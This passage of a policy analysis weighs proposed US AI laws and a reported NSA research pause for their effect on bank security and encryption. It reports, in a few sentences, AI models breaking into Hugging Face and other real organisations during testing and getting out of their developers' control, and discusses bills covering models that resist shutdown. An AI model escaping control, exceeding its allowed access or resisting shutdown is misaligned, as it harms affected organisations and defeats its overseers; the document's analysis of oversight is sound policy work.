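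Those definitions leave out much AI-assisted bank hacking. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the law might not cover a bank robbery in which a gang closely directs the model, however much the gang steals. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

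New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It puts a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The department will receive both incident reports from AI developers and breach reports from banks, so it should be better placed than California's emergency office to notice connections between them.

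### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, soon after Illinois passed a frontier AI bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

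Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was still in committee in the autumn. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place more requirements on larger developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed outside assessor.

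The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers hacking more fully than California's law. It keeps that law's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion but adds help with making a "cyber weapon", so a model could qualify even if people direct the attack. It also counts any loss of control as a critical incident, even if no one is injured, and gives developers 72 hours to report it. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as one.

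The $1 billion threshold is still high for a bank. Thieves took about $745,000 from South Korean financial firms in the autumn. An attack that disabled a supplier shared by many banks could pass the threshold, because the bill adds up all the damage from a single incident. However, the bill excludes losses in share value, including those from a market panic after an attack. It also covers only help that is "not publicly available", and leaves unclear whether help from a free open-weight model counts as public. Under the bill, Anthropic and the government would have argued over that question in June, when Anthropic pointed out that a Chinese model could write the same exploit as Fable 5.

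The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a secretary could impose a similar one under the bill and lift it before a judge considered the evidence.

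The developer would still have more protection than Anthropic had. It would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before an order was issued, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. Officials therefore could not send another export letter for this purpose, though they might cite a different reason, such as espionage.

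The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. It sets no delayed start date for this ban, but it would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California's requirements could lapse months before the federal ones began.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down an AI model that has gone wrong, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from answering and shut it down completely.

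The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order these steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A theft from a bank could reach $100 million far more easily than the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion. A model that resists shutdown or escapes its developer's control would also count, even if it did no damage.

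The secretary could act only after an incident, and incidents during structured testing would not count. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into. OpenAI could argue that the exception covers the break-in because its models were taking a test, and the government could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the models got out. Since the law is meant for runaway models, it should make clear whether the exception applies in such cases.

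A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would be denied if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The developer could also take the matter to a federal appeals court. The most useful clause for banks would require the secretary to write rules that take into account whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. To do this well, CISA would need to replace some of the staff it has lost.

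### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

In June, Anthropic proposed its own rules, asking Congress to require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). It named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one of four dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to the technical inspections aircraft must pass before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

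On 16 October Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured by a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls or a cyberattack. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A company spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

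Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could block a model first and defend the decision in court later. Going to court first would protect developers from another surprise like the one in June, but it could take weeks, and attackers can now turn a published patch into an exploit within a day or two.

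The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that any override should be "surgical". After the leak, the company conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In November Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposal is an early outline, and none of its five principles names an agency to carry it out.

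The waiting period would slow the growth of AI models' hacking ability along with their other abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a 90-day delay equals about two-thirds of a doubling. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

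### Other proposals, and a ban

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill, but had published no text by mid-September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block some models, subject to challenge in federal court. Cruz said the work concerned biological and nuclear threats, so the bill might do little about hacking.

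An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to licensing. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The most drastic proposal, made in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the abilities that developers would have to remove from their models under the agency's supervision. It would be hard to remove this ability without also removing a model's usefulness to defenders, because a bank needs the same skills to find its own flaws. The bill's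 definition of superintelligence also includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in and that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

| Option | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Penalty | Example |
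|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer agrees to share a model | Nobody | None | US framework of August 2026 |
| Compulsory disclosure | Training above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | SB 53, in force |
| Compulsory outside testing | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day | FRONTIER Act, a bill |
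| Power to block a model through a court | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | Commerce Department and a court | A court order halting the model | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Licensing | Release of a model above a set amount of computing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the nearest to a licence |
| Pause or ban | Any advanced development, or a system that matches people across many tasks | New cabinet-level agency | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution of the company | Sanders and Casar's bill |

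A law can combine several of these options. The EU's act requires disclosure and testing, and lets the Commission take a model off the market without going to court first.

US officials would need a new act of Congress to set up licensing, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Mark and Scher expect developers to challenge licensing as a restriction on free speech, but think a well-drafted system would probably survive. They worry more that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

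### The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue first that it is faster. The White House finished its framework two months after the June order. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the main rules would be due in late August, and the first safety frameworks in March 2028. The largest developers might not need an outside assessor until August 2028. By then, developers would have released several new generations of open-weight models, which were only months behind the best closed ones.

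That is a good reason not to rely on a new law for this year's models, but it doesn't justify delaying one. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, argues that governments need years to build up the staff and legal powers to oversee such technology, and should therefore start before they know exactly what they will need. Governments can also act quickly once they have the legal power, as the June export letter showed.

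Trust is another advantage of voluntary cooperation. Developers have given CAISI models with the safeguards removed and sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. A company that expects a fine may hand over only what the law requires. But even a willing developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and Anthropic took more than three months to discover that its models had broken into real organisations. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said in August that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient", and called for compulsory incident reports and a power to investigate.

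A law can protect some of this trust by keeping reports confidential. The FRONTIER Act would do so, but it would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue over violations of the reporting rules, which could make developers less candid.

Much of what governments know about hackers is secret, and supporters of a voluntary approach say public rules cannot make use of it. Keeping the tests secret while publishing the rules would solve most of this problem, but in a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would still have to show the developer everything the government had relied on. If the NSA had learned by spying on a foreign gang that the gang was using the developer's model, the government would have to reveal this to the developer or leave it out of the case. With a voluntary request, the government could act on the same intelligence without disclosing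 it.

Trump gave competition with China as his reason for calling off the first signing of the executive order. That competition is a strong argument against the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar. Sanders and Casar would also have the United States seek international agreements, but American developers would have to stop before China agreed to anything. Banks would then have to defend themselves against improving Chinese models without newer American ones. The argument is much weaker against disclosure and audits, which a company can complete without stopping work. The FRONTIER Act's costliest duties would reach only companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which can afford an assessor.

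### The case for binding law

The simplest argument for a law is that developers can decline a request. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked in June, and in September it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Defenders of the voluntary system can answer that no developer is publicly known to have refused the US government early access since August. But if developers comply because they fear another shutdown, as critics say, the system already depends on coercion, without the procedures a law would provide.

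Secret rules also make favouritism easier, as the Center for American Progress warns. A bank might get early access to a model because its chief executive is on good terms with the White House. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but without a published standard, an excluded bank could not tell whether favouritism was the reason.

Officials could still play favourites under a new law. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the new under secretary and sign the emergency orders, and a Commerce Secretary sent the June letter. The government could fix part of the problem without Congress by publishing criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. But a law would add deadlines, written reasons and court review, which would make favouritism easier to detect and challenge.

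Another problem is that a developer that holds back a model loses sales to rivals that don't, even though everyone shares the benefit of the delay. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can lower standards, but argues that good practice also spreads, because talented people prefer to work for responsible companies and rivals copy what attracts them. Anthropic's own record partly supports both views. An OpenAI model overtook Mythos Preview within months of Anthropic withholding it, but by then Anthropic had a newer model that scored just as well as OpenAI's.

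A common rule would keep cautious American developers from losing ground to careless domestic rivals, but not to Chinese ones. Sacks's complaint of regulatory capture points to another risk, that large companies will support rules only they can afford. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by exempting smaller developers from the expensive duties. Anthropic's June proposal would have covered smaller developers than the Act does, including companies with AI revenue above $500 million whose models used a tenth as much computing.

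### The case for hardening banks instead

Both sides of that argument assume that controlling developers would protect banks. Sceptics can reply that attackers will use open-weight models instead, as the South Korean attacker mostly did. Governments might do more good by spending money and attention on patching, monitoring and replacing old systems than on controlling American developers.

Controls on developers can be useful even though open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Suppose a rule delays the strongest closed model by 90 days and open-weight developers remain six months behind. Criminals would then get an equivalent model 90 days later than without the rule. That delay is about twice the median repair time of 43 days. The benefit would be smaller if Chinese developers advance independently, and there would be none if banks do not use the extra time to make repairs.

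Hardening banks is slow too, as South Korea's inspections showed, and it does not address the developer's part in an accident. A well-defended bank might keep out a model that had escaped from a test, but the model would move on to a less careful target, and only the developer could shut it down. Governments can both regulate developers and strengthen banks' defences, since different agencies do this work. In June, Anthropic proposed both duties on developers and public investment in resilience.

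Compulsory incident reporting has the strongest case of these proposals. It delays no release and costs little, and it would give bank supervisors information that they now get only if a developer notices a problem and chooses to share it. The case for a narrow emergency power is also strong, mainly because the government has already shown that it will restrict models without one. Licensing every frontier model is harder to justify as protection for banks while models nearly as good are free to download.

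### After the November elections

Trump had become more open to AI oversight during the autumn, but had not backed binding law. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

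On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). A president can create such a group without Congress but cannot give it new legal powers over companies. Clayton can coordinate the intelligence agencies and press other departments to use their existing powers, such as Commerce's export controls. The appointment continues the approach of the June order, which relied on the NSA. The FRONTIER Act would instead put a civilian department in charge and require it to publish its final orders.

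Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Before the election, House Democrats had begun planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Lieu helped lead the effort. Such a committee could demand the unpublished August framework, though the White House might resist.

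Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI had decided races outside some local contests and ballot measures, but it judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election. Every pending bill expires with the old Congress on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In early November Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). A law limited to incident reports and audits might be consistent with both statements, and it has some chance because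 several bills have Republican sponsors. A licensing law almost certainly would not be consistent with them. The next binding duties on American developers are New York's, which begin on 1 January unless Congress or a court intervenes.

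## The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 and the NSA's request

A month after the elections, AI developers and the US government disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which banks use to protect almost everything they send. No supplier can simply patch this kind of weakness. News outlets then reported that the NSA had asked the developers to stop looking for more.

### What banks use encryption and signatures for

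Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A digital signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone checks the bank's signature so that it doesn't send a password to an impostor. The phone and the bank then agree on a key for the session. Banks also sign and encrypt the transfers they send one another, so a thief who taps the line can't read a payment or change who receives it. A bank's computers check the supplier's signature on a software update before installing it. An attacker who could forge that signature could send every customer of the supplier a malicious program disguised as an update.

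The chip in a payment card shares a secret key with the customer's bank and uses it to produce a code for each payment. Digital signatures, and keys agreed between parties that don't already share a secret, instead depend on public-key methods, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. The unconfirmed reports about the December findings concern these methods. If the reports are right, logins, transfers and software updates are more exposed than the codes for card payments.

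### Why replacing an algorithm takes years

A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, including those without any mistakes, whereas a flaw in one program can be corrected by its supplier alone. Replacing an algorithm also requires changes at both ends of a connection. A bank cannot sign transfers with a new algorithm until the receiving banks and the central payment system can check the new signatures.

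Some of the work involves hardware, such as cash machines and the tamper-resistant boxes that hold a bank's keys. The new signatures are also bigger and may not fit into old message formats. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the newer American standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, an algorithm used in digital signatures, in 2005, but major browsers kept accepting website certificates based on it until about 2017.

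Banks can at least move to the "post-quantum" algorithms that NIST, the US standards agency, has published. These rely on different mathematics because a future quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

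They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods, give the exact dates of discovery, or explain why they saw no immediate threat. A likely reason, according to VandeHei, is that the developers had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

An algorithm can be weakened and still be safe for now. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve by the best published methods takes about 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take an attacker about ten trillion years. If a new method cut the work to 2^100 steps, cryptographers might call the curve broken, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would take about two weeks. Nobody has published the number of steps for the December findings, so outsiders cannot tell how close the findings are to a practical attack.

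They also don't know which algorithms are affected. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Other clues point to elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred an attack on 256-bit curves from the algorithms flagged in NSA guidance. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. These accounts are compatible with the Financial Times report, but if both are right, the news about RSA-2048 should only partly reassure banks, because much of the web depends on elliptic curves.

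Britain's NCSC confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use but saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) adds that the US had briefed the NCSC, which considered the discovery new and valid. The NCSC's confirmation is useful support because the agency has its own specialists, although it learned of the discovery from its American partners.

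The secrecy creates a risk for banks. Soghoian, an independent security expert, warns that people without solid information may rush to change their encryption and cause outages. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

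### How fast banks have to switch

The NSA's call on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the switch went to the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, not to banks (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use, some of them common on websites. Those networks already faced a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

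The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a wider statement that listed financial services among the sectors responsible for providing secure services. They assessed that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move. Banks rent computing power from several of these companies, so part of the change will reach banks through their suppliers.

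The timetables that governments and financial authorities had already set run well into the 2030s:

| Measure | Dates | Binding on banks? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical rules under DORA, the EU's bank resilience law | Apply since January 2025, with no date for post-quantum encryption | Yes |
| British NCSC guidance (March 2025) | Plan by 2028, most urgent changes by 2031, everything by 2035 | No |
| EU roadmap for member states (June 2025) | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 | No |
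| G7 Cyber Expert Group roadmap for finance (January 2026) | Critical systems by about 2030 to 2032, everything by 2035 | No |

The DORA rules require a bank to update or change its encryption where necessary as code-breaking methods improve. If it cannot, it must protect itself in other ways. The ECB could therefore already ask a bank in Frankfurt what it had changed after the December announcement. But the bank would struggle to answer, because neither the governments nor the developers have named the affected algorithms. For now it can list where it uses each public-key method, find out when suppliers will support the replacements, and start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

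In the United States, the bank regulators' 2001 security standards set no deadline for banks to adopt new encryption. NIST had proposed discouraging RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at common key strengths after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Soghoian reports that on 3 December NIST promised an earlier timetable, which would apply directly to federal agencies but would probably influence what examiners expect of banks.

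Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. A large bank would find that pace hard to match because it depends on more old equipment and on other institutions. Waiting is also risky because a later switch cannot protect data that has already been copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. A payment instruction from 2026 will be of little use to a thief in 2032, but a customer's identity documents may still be valuable.

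### What the NSA reportedly asked for

According to Faisal, The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, who said the request was weeks old.

Reuters' two unnamed sources said that Google had also paused, and one said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The rules would give the agency a first look at significant findings and limit commercial users' ability to use AI models to find weaknesses in algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these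 would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The public statements leave the reported request unconfirmed:

| Claim | Who has made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI, the US government and the NCSC | Confirmed |
| The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI | On the record, without technical details |
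| The NSA asked developers to pause research | Unnamed sources in several outlets | Neither confirmed nor directly denied by the NSA |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Reuters's sources | Disputed; VandeHei found it unclear whether all did |
| The NSA has proposed rules for future research | Reuters's sources | Unconfirmed, with their legal form unknown |

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with AI companies as protecting them from foreign spies. This statement does not rule out a request to pause research in one field, which the NSA could believe would not slow technology in general. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not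 say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work was done and "who sees what when". His comment suggests that the government had made some decisions, but he did not confirm the reported request.

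### The case for delay

The best argument for a pause is that a practical attack would be possible long before banks could replace the algorithm. A software supplier can usually fix a flaw before publishing the details, but this repair takes years and involves every bank, so ordinary disclosure practice works badly. Anything more the developers discover in the meantime could also be stolen, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could take the developers' work and use it to crack encryption.

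A request for secrecy has worked before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard knew of a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the design against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academics independently discovered and published it around 1990, about 16 years later. With AI, a similar secret would probably last much less time now.

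One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If secrecy kept a discovery from rivals for 90 days, that would cover only about 6 percent of the four years until the end of 2030, the EU's target for switching encryption in high-risk uses. This calculation is crude, because a rival might find the same weakness sooner, or might need much longer even with an equally strong model. But a short pause can't protect banks unless they also switch encryption much faster.

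### The case against stopping the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She reasoned that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her argument with approval. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts think controls would hurt national security.

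Research also tests the replacements before banks depend on them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but if banks had already built HAWK into their payment systems, they would have faced a second expensive replacement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is changing its algorithms anyway. He made an exception for AI undermining all the mathematical problems that encryption relies on.

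On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. If a pause covered this kind of work, banks would be moving to algorithms that researchers had stopped testing with the most capable code-breaking models.

The argument for a pause therefore applies best to research on attacking elliptic curves, and the argument against it to research that tests the new standards. Developing a working attack on elliptic curves creates an obvious danger, and banks already know they must replace this kind of encryption. Testing the new standards has more benefit and, while few systems depend on them, less risk. The distinction isn't perfect, because the same technique may work on both, and research on the old algorithms also helps banks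 judge how quickly they have to move.

### The NSA's double interest

The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a first look at new findings would help it do both. It could warn banks sooner, or use an attack against foreign targets while developers kept the findings quiet. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The NCSC described the discovery as new, which is weak evidence that its allies had not told it of an earlier one.

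The agency's history makes the suspicion reasonable. In 2014 NIST withdrew its recommendation of a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which many cryptographers believed contained an NSA back door. But in 2026 the NSA publicly urged a move away from weakened algorithms, sooner than even the companies expected, VandeHei reports. If the agency were interested only in reading other people's messages, it would have had reason to stay silent. Soghoian wants NIST, which sets the civilian standards, to speak for the government instead, and wants outside cryptographers briefed and allowed to talk. That would help banks, which need to know which systems to change first and can't check a classified answer.

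### A request compared with an order

The NSA needs no statute to make a request, and a developer can legally refuse it. But outsiders cannot see or challenge the reasons for the request, or know when the pause will end. After the June export letter that shut down Anthropic's models, a developer may also doubt that it is free to refuse.

An order would need a legal basis, and existing laws fit poorly. A 1951 law lets the government keep patent applications secret, but it does not cover research that nobody has tried to patent. Export controls would keep only foreign employees away from the work. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, so an order against publishing results would probably face a serious challenge. Reuters noted that the government tried to control advanced encryption in the 1990s and failed.

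The reported clearance rule would also greatly affect foreign researchers. One of Reuters's sources said some feared that the government would classify their own work and bar them from seeing it. American developers could lose researchers they need for testing the new algorithms, and European banks could lose a source of advice.

A temporary power to stop developers from sharing a working attack would be easier to justify than a power to stop research. The danger is specific, and a court can judge whether banks and other users have had time to switch. Somebody outside the NSA should decide, because the agency could benefit from keeping the attack to itself. As far as the public knows, the reported pause has none of these limits. By one source's estimate, Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of research to it.
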